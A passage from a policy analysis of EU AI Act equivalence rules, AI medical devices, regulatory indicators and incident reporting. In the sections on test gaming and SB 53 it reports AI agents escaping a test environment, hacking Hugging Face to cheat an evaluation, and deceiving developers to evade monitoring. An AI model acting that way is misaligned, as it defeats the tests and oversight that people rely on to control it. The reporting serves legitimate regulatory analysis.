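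Critics sometimes underrate the case for sector rules. An AI brake is dangerous because of the truck it is fitted to, so an inspector who understands trucks is more likely to ask the right questions about stopping distances, blind spots and wet floors. With a single law, a small manufacturer needs only one set of documents, and inspectors cannot give it contradictory orders. Sector rules can also be more exact. A requirement to "detect a standing person at six metres in poor light" would protect workers better than one to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy". But the Commission would have to write rules that exact, and it may instead copy the AI Act's general phrases into an annex.

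As of December 2026, there appears to be no public draft of the machinery act or of an act under Article 2(13), and no public consultation on either. Ståhl and Romani mention that the Commission "has launched a proposal" to amend the Machinery Regulation, but they probably mean the mandate in the AI Omnibus. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a machinery act and can extend this by another two. The Commission therefore needs to finish by early April 2028, which would leave manufacturers only four months to redesign their products.

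### Equivalent safety in aviation and rail

Aviation authorities routinely make equivalence findings. Under American rules, a manufacturer that cannot meet a particular airworthiness requirement may still get its aircraft approved if other features compensate and provide "an equivalent level of safety". European rules allow the same. For example, one rule requires an alarm that warns pilots when cabin pressure falls to the level found at 10,000 feet. At an airport above that height, the alarm would sound on the runway. A manufacturer could propose a higher altitude threshold for take-off and landing there, with extra safeguards to ensure that the alarm returns to its normal setting during the flight.

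The manufacturer has to identify the requirement it doesn't meet, describe the compensating features, and show with calculations or tests why they are enough. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether they are, and records its reasons in a memorandum. The comparison works because each requirement has a narrow purpose. The purpose of the cabin alarm is clear, so the engineers only have to establish whether the pilots would still be warned in time.

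Findings of equivalent safety can be badly wrong. Aviation rules were written without large lithium-ion batteries in mind, so the FAA set special conditions for those on the Boeing 787, which by law had to establish safety equivalent to the existing rules. Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 two batteries failed within two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. That was at least 200 times the predicted rate. The FAA grounded the American fleet with an airworthiness directive, a binding order to fix or stop using an aircraft. It let the planes fly again in April, after Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in steel.

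The FAA could correct its mistake within days because battery fires are conspicuous, airlines must report them, and the fleet's flight hours are known. Discrimination by a recruitment program is harder to see, so deliberate monitoring will be needed to discover errors in an equivalence finding for AI.

European railways have a more explicit procedure, in a 2013 Commission regulation on risk assessment. A company that wants to make a significant change, known as the proposer, must list the hazards and show that it controls each one. It can do so by following a recognised code of practice, by estimating the risk explicitly, or by comparing the new system with a *reference system* already in use. The reference system has to meet four conditions:

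- it has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today;
- it has similar functions and interfaces;
- it works under similar operating conditions;
- it works under similar environmental conditions.

Suppose a railway wants to replace the radar that detects cars stuck on a level crossing with a camera and an AI program. The radar is a natural reference system because it does the same task at the same place. But fog affects a camera more than radar, so the railway has to show separately that the camera is at least as safe in fog. It could add a second sensor or close the crossing in bad weather. An independent assessment body examines the evidence, and the railway, as the proposer, then declares in writing that it has all the identified hazards under control. If the system performs worse than expected in service, the national safety authority can restrict or suspend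 operations.

The railway rules also address a problem found in environmental law, where small reductions in protection can add up to a large one. When a proposer decides whether a change is significant, it must also consider all recent safety-related changes that it judged insignificant at the time. The Commission could do the same under Article 2(13) by testing each new limitation together with the earlier ones.

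When engineers estimate a risk explicitly under the railway rules, a technical failure that could directly kill many people is acceptable if it occurs at most once in a billion operating hours. The AI Act has no comparable figure for a misdiagnosis or an unfair rejection. The reference-system method is more promising for AI because it only requires a comparison with an existing system, but an AI system may fail in situations where its predecessor never did. A camera that matches a radar's average performance could still miss every white van in snow. Similar functions are weak evidence of similar failures, so a fair comparison would test the difficult cases separately.

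### Food and personal data

Aviation and rail regulators usually compare designs. In trade and data protection, governments have to compare whole systems of rules, which is closer to the Commission's task.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) covers food safety and animal and plant health. Article 4 requires a country to accept another's measures as equivalent, even if they differ from its own, when the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importer's chosen level of protection. The exporting country must also let the importer's inspectors in. For instance, if the importer requires poultry plants to chill carcasses in a particular way, an exporter that uses another method can submit tests showing equally low levels of salmonella.

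The importing country also has a duty, under guidance from the WTO's committee, to explain the purpose of its measure and the level of protection it wants, and normally to respond to a request within six months. In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a country need not express that level as a number, but may not leave it so vague that nobody can apply the rules. If a country does not define the level, judges may infer it from the measures the country applies. The AI Act repeatedly refers to a "level of protection" without defining it. Following the Appellate Body's approach, the Commission could write down what each duty in the Act achieves and for whom before it looks at any product law.

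Importing countries also keep checking after they recognise equivalence. The United States opened its market to fresh Brazilian beef in 2016. In March 2017, after Brazilian police had accused meat inspectors of taking bribes, American officials began to inspect every shipment. They refused 11% of the fresh beef, compared with about 1% of meat from the rest of the world, and suspended imports in June. The American authorities found a problem that was not in Brazil's written rules because they had their own border data and did not depend on Brazil's assurances.

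Data protection is the closest legal parallel, because fundamental rights are at stake and the Commission decides whether protection is equivalent. Under the GDPR, companies may freely send personal data to a country outside the EU if the Commission has decided that protection there is adequate. In its first *Schrems* judgment (2015), the Court of Justice interpreted "adequate" as "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. The other country may use different means, but they must work in practice. The Court annulled the Commission's decision on the United States, known as Safe Harbour, because the Commission had not established that American law limited the authorities' access to Europeans' data or gave people a legal remedy.

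The Commission negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, and found it adequate in 2016. The Court struck that decision down in 2020. It held that American surveillance programmes still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the new ombudsperson who dealt with complaints was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence services. The Court had faulted the Commission in 2015 for making no finding on American safeguards, and this time it rejected the finding the Commission had made. The Commission adopted a third decision in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

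Courts usually give the Commission wide discretion in technical matters, but in the first *Schrems* case the Court reviewed the Commission's finding strictly because of the importance of the right and the number of people affected. A delegated act under Article 2(13) that limits safeguards against discrimination might get the same treatment. The correction was slow, though. Safe Harbour lasted 15 years and Privacy Shield four before the Court struck them down, and neither judgment could retrieve the data that companies had already sent.

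Max Schrems could start his case by complaining to a data protection authority about his own Facebook account. A patient would find it harder to challenge a delegated act under Article 2(13). She would first have to learn that the AI used in her diagnosis was exempt from a particular duty, and then persuade a national court to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice. Member states, Parliament and the Council can go to the Court directly, but normally only within about two months.

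| Field | Who must prove what | Evidence | How authorities correct a wrong finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Manufacturer: other features make up for the unmet requirement | Calculations, tests, published reasons | Binding order to repair or ground the aircraft |
| Rail | Proposer: the new system is at least as safe as the reference | Hazard list, comparison, independent assessment | Safety authority restricts or suspends operations |
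| Food | Exporting country: its measures achieve the importer's level of protection | Scientific data, inspections, trade history | Border checks, then suspension of imports |
| Personal data | Commission: the other country's protection is essentially equivalent | Foreign law and practice, legal remedies | Periodic review, or annulment by the Court of Justice |
| AI Act, Article 2(13) | Commission: product law matches the duty and overall protection does not fall | Not specified | New delegated act, new legislation or annulment; no required review |

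In the first three fields, the party that wants the alternative has to gather the evidence, and somebody else decides. Under Article 2(13), the Commission gathers the evidence and decides, much as it does for personal data. The first arrangement is better, and the Commission could adopt it by asking the industries that want relief to submit a case for each duty, publishing what they send, and inviting patients' and workers' groups to respond. Nothing in the AI Act prevents this. Expecting companies to gather the evidence is reasonable because they know their products and would benefit from the limitation.

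### An AI diagnostic device under both laws

A program that helps a dermatologist by flagging photographs of moles that may be melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is a medical device under the MDR. Because a wrong answer could delay treatment, a notified body has to assess the program before sale. This requirement also makes it a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing stresses that such devices remain subject to both laws even after the AI Omnibus.

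*Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, by the device industry association MedTech Europe, argues against that arrangement. A company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage safety throughout the product's life. A separate procedure for the AI, the association argues, would repeat this without adding a meaningful check for patients. The association has a point about the content of the checks, but the AI Act does not require a separate procedure. Under Article 43(3), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the manufacturer follows the device law's assessment procedure, which then includes the AI Act's requirements. The question for Article 2(13) is therefore whether those extra requirements achieve anything that the MDR doesn't.

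Article 10 of the AI Act, on data governance, requires the provider to know where its training and testing data came from and to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. The provider must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures against them.

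The MDR has no rule on training data, but manufacturers must show with clinical evidence that the finished device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. They must also make software reliable and develop it according to the state of the art. If they run a clinical investigation, the plan must describe how representative the participants are of the target population.

Testing a medical program's results may protect health as well as checking its training data. If the program finds a patient's melanoma, she benefits however carefully the manufacturer documented its photographs. Testing results can even be more protective, because a model can go wrong despite excellent data. One could fairly argue for equivalence because a large clinical study with enough patients from every relevant group would catch the same errors as Article 10.

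The argument depends on the study looking at groups separately. In the following invented example, the manufacturer tests its program on 1,000 confirmed melanomas.

| Patients | Melanomas | Detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 950 | 874 | 92% |
| Darker skin | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **904** | **90.4%** |

Under the MDR, the program passes if it detects 90% of melanomas, as its manufacturer promised. Melanoma is rarer in people with darker skin, so their results barely affect the average. A careful notified body would ask for separate results by skin tone, and the MDR's general rules on risk give it grounds to do so. But the MDR doesn't expressly require those figures or equal performance across skin tones. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the provider to look for such bias and act on it.

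The manufacturer could also fully satisfy device law by stating in the instructions that the program is only for lighter skin. As long as doctors read the instructions, the program would not falsely reassure any patient with darker skin. Health risks would fall to an acceptable level, but one group would lose the benefit of earlier diagnosis, which is a poor result for non-discrimination. The AI Act might not prevent this either, because Article 10 requires data to be representative of the people for whom the provider intends the system. The Act would at least require the provider to examine the bias and consider how to reduce it, perhaps by collecting more photographs.

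Under Article 2(13), only the product laws in Section A of Annex I count towards equivalence. The EU's Race Equality Directive already forbids discrimination in healthcare, but it is not one of those laws, so it cannot be used to defend the limitation. The MDR has to provide the protection by itself.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The dermatologist should be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the temptation to trust it too much, and interpret its output or disregard it. The nearest MDR rules require manufacturers to provide clear instructions and to reduce the risk of errors in use, taking account of users' training and working conditions.

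For health, the MDR again matches the AI Act reasonably well. Manufacturers usually test whether doctors can use a device safely, and such a test could include photographs that the program gets wrong. If nine out of ten dermatologists notice the error, the device supports real oversight, whatever the law calls it. A test that checks only whether doctors press the right buttons will miss the danger that they believe the program too readily even when they use it correctly. The MDR's wording permits both kinds of test, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act explicitly names over-reliance, so the provider can't overlook it.

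Oversight under the AI Act is also meant to reduce risks to fundamental rights. A dermatologist who knows that the program performs badly on darker skin can order a biopsy despite its result. She needs that information from the provider, but a usability test designed around safety for the average patient may not reveal that she lacks it.

Limiting Article 14 would also weaken a duty that the Commission isn't allowed to change. The hospital, as deployer, must still assign competent people to oversee the program, but it might be unable to fulfil that duty if the manufacturer no longer had to build in the means for oversight. The second condition in Article 2(13) is meant for this sort of interaction between duties.

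| AI Act duty | Nearest MDR rules | Equivalent for health? | Equivalent for non-discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance (Art. 10) | Clinical evidence, reliable software, risk management | Arguable, if the evidence covers each patient group | Weak: no express duty to look for bias or correct it |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Reducing errors in use, instructions | Arguable, if tests include wrong outputs that look plausible | Weak: no duty aimed at unfair treatment |

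The Commission can assess each duty part by part, because Article 2(13) allows limits "to the extent that" the product law is equivalent. It could accept the MDR's clinical evidence in place of the AI Act's general quality checks on data but keep the duty to examine bias. Article 73 of the AI Act already divides incident reporting in this way. Providers of AI medical devices report under the AI Act only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and they report incidents that harm patients' health under the MDR.

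Such a delegated act may never apply to medical devices. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would also change the AI Act's Annex I (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The reform would move devices from Section A to Section B, like machinery, so most AI Act requirements would not apply to them. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes the change as a "disruptive shift" in how the AI Act applies to devices. BVMed, the German device manufacturers' association, calls the move the more coherent solution because the EU could then write relevant AI requirements into the MDR.

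Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) criticises the version of this idea that Parliament's committees put forward during the AI Omnibus negotiations. AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning, and the campaign group doubts that "mirroring" those obligations in device law would make up for the loss. Parliament failed to secure the change in May 2026, but it remains under consideration in the separate reform of device law. Parliament's health committee has since approved a version of that reform that largely retains the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that fewer independent checks, combined with exemptions from the AI Act, could create new risks for patients.

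If the reform becomes law in this form, Article 2(13) will no longer cover the melanoma program, because the article applies only to products in Section A. The AI Act duties would no longer apply to the program, and neither would the condition that device law must match a duty before the Commission limits it. Patients' protection from bias would then depend on whether and how soon the EU writes a duty to look for bias into the MDR.

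## Outcome data that AI regulators could track

If the Commission wrongly decides that device law protects patients as well as an AI Act duty does, the error will show up in clinics, not in the text of either law. To detect it, authorities need *indicators*, quantities they measure repeatedly to track how companies apply the rules or how much harm occurs.

### Indicators from the rule to the harm

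Authorities can measure something at every stage between a rule and the harm it should prevent. Staff numbers are easy to collect, but a well-staffed authority may still fail to protect people. Data on injuries and unfair rejections matter most, but they arrive late and depend on who reports them. A regulator that tracks the following seven indicators could trace a rise in harm back to the stage where protection failed.

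| Indicator | Numerator ÷ denominator | Source | How it can mislead | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity: whether enough people can check systems | Technical staff working on AI ÷ high-risk systems on the national market | Member states' reports on resources, due every two years | Staff may have no time to inspect | Governments relabel existing staff as AI specialists |
| Registration: how much of the market authorities can see | Registered high-risk systems ÷ estimated high-risk systems in use | EU register, business surveys | Exempt older systems may never enter | Providers declare systems harmless |
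| Defects: how many systems break the rules | Systems with a serious breach ÷ systems inspected at random | Inspection files | The rate rises when inspectors become stricter | Companies show inspectors a special version |
| Test failures: how systems perform on a standard safety test | Failed cases ÷ all cases in the test | Independent laboratories | The test may no longer resemble real use | Developers train systems on the test |
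| Correction: how quickly providers repair faults | Serious faults corrected for all users within 30 days ÷ all serious faults reported to providers | Provider records, user complaints | Many easy repairs can hide one dangerous delay | Providers start the clock late |
| Remedies: whether people who suffer harm get help | Justified complaints that bring a remedy within six months ÷ all justified complaints | Authorities, equality bodies, courts | It leaves out everyone who never complains | Authorities reject more complaints |
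| Serious incidents: how often grave harm occurs | Serious incidents ÷ million decisions or hours of use | Provider reports, system logs | Better reporting looks like more harm | Providers dispute the cause or avoid looking |

Regulators would find it harder to obtain the number of decisions a system makes than the number of harms it causes. High-risk systems must keep logs, so companies could often count a system's decisions in a year, but the AI Act does not require them to send authorities the total. With that yearly total for each system, regulators could distinguish a more dangerous system from one that more employers use.

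The defect rate is the most informative of the seven if inspectors choose systems at random. Suppose 10% of the systems on a market are defective. Inspectors who follow up tips might find defects in 40% of the systems they check, and in 60% a year later because the tips have improved. The published rate would rise by half even though the true rate was still 10%. Tax authorities avoid this problem by auditing a small random sample of taxpayers as well as the suspicious ones, and using the random sample to estimate evasion. Market surveillance authorities could do the same.

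New York City shows the risk of relying on an authority's own figures. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. The city agency enforcing the rule reviewed 32 companies and found one violation. The State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations. The agency had also received only two complaints in about two years, but job applicants rarely know enough about the software to complain. Anyone relying on the agency's violation rate or complaint count would have concluded that nearly all employers obeyed the law.

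Standard tests have a different weakness, which is that they can be cheated. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test, and on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. AI systems can cheat even if nobody programs them to. In summer 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. A regulator therefore needs to keep part of any test secret, change the test regularly and compare the results with performance in use.

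Companies have a more ordinary reason to improve the indicator instead of the product. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a software vendor that chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm. Buyers require a minimum level of auditability, and authorities need evidence to punish the vendor. The vendor does best by meeting that minimum exactly, because making the system easier to audit costs money and makes punishment more likely. It then prevents only as much harm as the risk of punishment justifies. Burnat and Davidson call this *proxy compliance*. It gets worse when buyers cannot easily switch to another vendor, because they have less reason to look for faults.

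In the model's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. A vendor with locked-in customers reduces it to 37%. Making it easier for customers to switch lowers the chance to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. These figures are illustrative, and the example assumes that the audits are as effective as certain detection. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that the indicators providers produce about themselves will improve first. Incident reports help in the model because they give authorities evidence that the vendor does not control, but under the AI Act the vendor usually writes the report.

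### Serious incidents under the AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aims as to warn authorities early and hold providers clearly accountable. An incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several kinds of harm, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*.

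| Harm | Latest deadline after the company learns of the incident |
|---|---|
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and a provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It may send an incomplete report first. The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. That authority informs the Commission and, if fundamental rights are at stake, the national bodies that protect them. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell both the provider and the authority.

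The resulting data will probably cover physical harm better than discrimination. A death is hard to overlook, and recognizing one requires no legal judgment. But if a ranking program puts women at the bottom of the list, the provider has nothing to report until it concludes that someone broke discrimination law. That may be the provider itself or one of its customers, and both may prefer not to investigate. A low number of reported fundamental-rights incidents would therefore be weak evidence that people's rights are safe.

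It is also unclear when the duty begins. Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026 because the AI Omnibus did not postpone it. But the postponed rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027 at the earliest, so providers probably have nothing to report before then. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the Commission's final guidance to apply from August 2026, but no final version appears to be public as of December 2026.

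Even then, the number of reports will start low because the exemption for systems already on the market appears to cover Article 73 too. Suppose exempt systems make half of all high-risk decisions in 2028 but only a quarter in 2031, because companies have replaced many of them. The share of decisions subject to reporting would rise from 50% to 75%, so the number of reports would grow by half even if AI became no more dangerous.

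Industry groups wanted to merge the reports required by Article 73 with the notices that companies send under the GDPR after a data breach, but the legislators kept Article 73. Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), a submission from a European civil liberties network, opposed the merger and argued that providers should notify every responsible authority themselves. Companies can reasonably object to describing the same event twice on different forms, and a shared form would solve that. Replacing the reports with GDPR notices would be worse, because harms that involve no data breach, such as an unfair ranking, would disappear from the figures.

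### Frontier developers in California and the EU

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act has also required these developers to report incidents since August 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help demonstrate compliance, adds detailed deadlines for these reports.

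| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; certain deception by a model | Much the same harms as Article 73, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
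| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Events, model, harm, likely causes and response |
| Follow-up | None required by the basic form | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report |
| Published totals | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | None required |

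California's threshold is high. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and that three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

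The attack on Hugging Face tested this definition within months. Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the attack met every part of the fourth category, especially the last. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a state official told legislators in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". About 700 agents had joined it. People learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI allowed two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but they could study only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards.

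The European code would probably have covered the attack, at least to the extent that it involved OpenAI's released model, because the code lists cyberattacks as a kind of serious breach. There appears to be no public record of a report to the AI Office, but such reports are confidential, so one may have been filed.

The Californian office defends its law by saying that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The concern is fair, since officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook the important one. But a law that requires reports only after a mass disaster tells the state little that it wouldn't learn from the news. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring a brief notice whenever an event is unexpected, demonstrates advanced capabilities in a dangerous field or exposes a security failure, and requiring detailed reports only for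 the worst cases. The statute's four-item form, which Counsel Stack reproduces, would suit the brief notices because it takes little time to complete.

Neither system appears to have produced a public total by December 2026. According to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027. If that report lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether the models behaved well, the threshold was too high or companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible Assembly committee, said in August that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

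The office has two other sources. Members of the public can use its reporting portal, described in the California Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and large developers must send it confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries matter because companies often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them. But Arnold and Llerena point out that if a company has to disclose only the assessments it makes, it has an incentive to make fewer of them. Minimum requirements for the assessments would reduce that incentive.

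In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has also called for a stronger law since the attack. In November, the Governor of California announced "next steps" on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the state widens the definition of an incident, the number of reports will rise for that reason alone, so it should keep publishing a separate count under the old definition for a few years.

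### Incident collections based on the news

Until official figures exist, journalists and politicians will mostly cite public collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts cases from anyone, usually supported by news articles. Editors check whether an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did, and group all articles about the same event as one incident. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a 55% increase.

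The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search news articles, classify those that describe harm or a danger of harm from AI, and group the ones that seem to concern the same event. It typically finds several hundred events a month, about as many as the other collection records in a year. Most of this difference comes from the automatic search, which catches cases that no volunteer would submit but may also list one event twice or mistake a warning about AI for an incident.

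Neither collection measures how often harm occurs, because journalists choose what to write about. Suppose robotaxis have ten accidents in a year and the press covers eight, while ranking programs unfairly reject 10,000 applicants and the press covers two. At the same rates of coverage, ten more accidents would add eight incidents to the database, while 10,000 more unfair rejections would add two.

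Coverage also changes over time. The first lawyer to cite court cases invented by a chatbot made headlines around the world, but later incidents of the same kind may go unreported. Editors now also use "AI" for software they would once have called an algorithm, which makes older harms look new. A 55% rise could therefore come from more harm, more use, more reporters on the subject or a mixture of these.

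The databases are better for finding new kinds of harm. Newspapers wrote about apps that undress people in photographs long before the EU banned them. An authority cannot calculate a trend from the databases, but by reading them every month it may learn which questions to add to its own forms.

### When fewer incidents produce more reports

Official reports have a similar problem, which a small calculation makes clear. The numbers are invented.

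| | Before the new rule | After the new rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Share reported | 20% | 30% | +50% |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 240 | +20% |

The new rule has prevented a fifth of the harm, but the official figures make it look like a failure. If 25% of incidents had been reported, the number of reports would not have changed. Mistaking a rise in harm for an improvement is more dangerous. If true incidents rise from 1,000 to 1,200 and the share reported drops from 20% to 15%, reports fall by 10%, from 200 to 180, while 200 more people suffer harm.

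The share of AI incidents that companies report will almost certainly change. In the first years after December 2027, companies will be learning what they have to report and authorities will be publishing guidance, so the number of reports should rise even if systems improve. Later, a government could lower the number by making the form longer, or by fining companies that report and ignoring those that don't. The reports alone can't show whether their number changed because of reporting habits or because of the incidents themselves.

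Incident reporting systems in hospitals have missed most of the harm that patients suffered. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that these systems had captured only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients in hospital. Staff had not recognised most of the missing events as something to report. In an earlier study at three American hospitals, reviewers searched 795 patient records for warning signs, such as an antidote to an overdose, and found 354 cases of harm, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

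Aviation is the usual model for incident reporting. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the authority that can take away their licences. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

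NASA warns that these reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to submit them. Confidential reports from engineers and users would help an AI regulator discover unfamiliar faults early, but to measure reliably how often faults occur, it also needs data that do not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

### Finding incidents that nobody reported

A *random audit* is the closest equivalent to the hospital reviews. Inspectors could draw a sample of logged decisions from recruitment programs and examine each one as if someone had complained. This would be expensive and intrusive because they would need access to the logs and the applications behind them, but the sample can be small compared with the whole market. They could also submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, to catch discrimination that can't be seen in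 any single file.

*Surveys* reach people who never contact an authority. When the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights surveyed people from ethnic minorities and immigrant families in 2015 and 2016, only 12% of those who had felt discriminated against had reported the latest incident. But applicants who don't know that a program ranked them can't report it in a survey, so surveys work better for chatbots, exam software or welfare decisions than for hidden scoring.

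*Matching* uses two lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Suppose inspectors independently sample case files and find 100 incidents, 30 of which are among the 240 reported in the example. Providers have then reported about 30% of incidents, so the true total is about 240 ÷ 0.30 = 800. If inspectors had done the same a year earlier and found 20 of their 100 incidents among 200 reports, the estimate would have been 1,000. The authority would then see that incidents had fallen even though reports had risen.

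The method assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is often false, because obvious accidents tend to appear on both lists and subtle discrimination on neither. If the inspectors' sample contained mainly obvious cases and 50 of the 100 matched, the estimate would drop to 480 and leave out 320 incidents. Estimating deaths, injuries and discrimination separately reduces the error, as does drawing one of the lists at random.

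Matching also requires records that refer to the same event in the same way. Providers of medical AI report injuries under device law, so a count of AI Act reports will leave out those injuries, and a count of device reports may not show which devices used AI. Including the same product number on both forms would be enough to connect them.

### How the AI Omnibus changed the data

The AI Omnibus altered some of the records that researchers would need for such comparisons, including the registration entry for supposedly harmless systems in high-risk categories. Legislators deleted two points from Annex VIII, section B. Point 7 required "a short summary of the grounds" for considering the system harmless, and point 9 required the names of the member states where the system was available. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the original form.

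The form still asks for the system's purpose and the legal condition the provider relies on. A company might state that its job-application program performs only a narrow procedural task. Under the old form, it would also have had to explain why, for instance that the program copies dates and job titles into a table and leaves the ranking to a person. A competitor or trade union that knew the program sorted the candidates could have spotted the contradiction. Now they may have to guess from the program's stated purpose.

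The European Union's legislators justify the shorter form in recital 22 as more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. They note that the provider must still document its full assessment, which authorities can request. This argument has some merit, because short summaries easily turn into stock phrases and a provider that sells software online may simply list all 27 EU countries. But the shorter form saves very little, perhaps €59,000 a year across the EU. Liberties had warned before the proposal that weakening the duty to justify exemptions would make them less transparent.

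The loss of statistical data is larger than it appears from the two lines. A national authority can no longer use the register to count the supposedly harmless systems in its market, so it cannot draw a random sample of them without first asking providers. Researchers cannot sort the exemptions by reason to find arguments that suddenly become popular. An authority can still get these facts by requesting assessments one at a time, but it would have to build the data set itself.

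The revision also changed the rules on monitoring after sale. Every provider of a high-risk system needs a monitoring plan, and the 2024 text required the Commission to adopt a binding template for it by February 2026. The legislators replaced that requirement with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, that includes a voluntary template. In its proposal (reproduced on IPEX, a document exchange for European parliaments), the Commission presents the change as giving providers more flexibility. Recital 41 adds that providers can tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

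That argument is stronger than the one for the shorter registration form. A maker of cancer software should track missed tumours and a recruitment firm should track rejection rates, so a long common form would waste both companies' time. Different plans are a problem, though, when companies make similar products. One recruitment provider may compare the rejection rates of men and women every month, while another counts complaints once a year. Both plans can be lawful, but nobody can combine their figures or tell whose program is fairer.

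Regulators could ask every provider for the same few figures: the number of decisions, complaints and serious faults in a year, and the share of faults corrected within 30 days. Leaving the rest of the plan open would preserve most of the flexibility. The Commission can still request these figures in its voluntary template, and national authorities can encourage providers to report them. But the template may arrive only three months before the duties for Annex III uses begin, and by then companies that prepared early will have designed their own plans.

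Some incident reports will also take a new route. Providers under the AI Office's exclusive supervision must send them to the AI Office, which passes the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a large model developer with its European headquarters in Dublin sells the recruitment program and it discriminates against an applicant in Lyon, the developer reports to the AI Office, which informs the Irish authority. Under the general rule, the report would have gone to the French authority. A single office may recognise a pattern across countries sooner. But national totals will mix incidents that happened in a country with incidents caused by companies based there, unless the AI Office also records where each person was harmed.

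## Statistical tests for whether protection has fallen

A test that finds no significant change does not show that protection has stayed the same. Suppose authorities have solved the under-reporting problem and count every serious incident involving recruitment programs. They find 40 in the year before legislators relax a rule and 44 in the year after, with the same number of decisions in both years. A statistician reports no significant change, and a minister wrongly infers that protection is unchanged.

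### Why "no significant change" proves little

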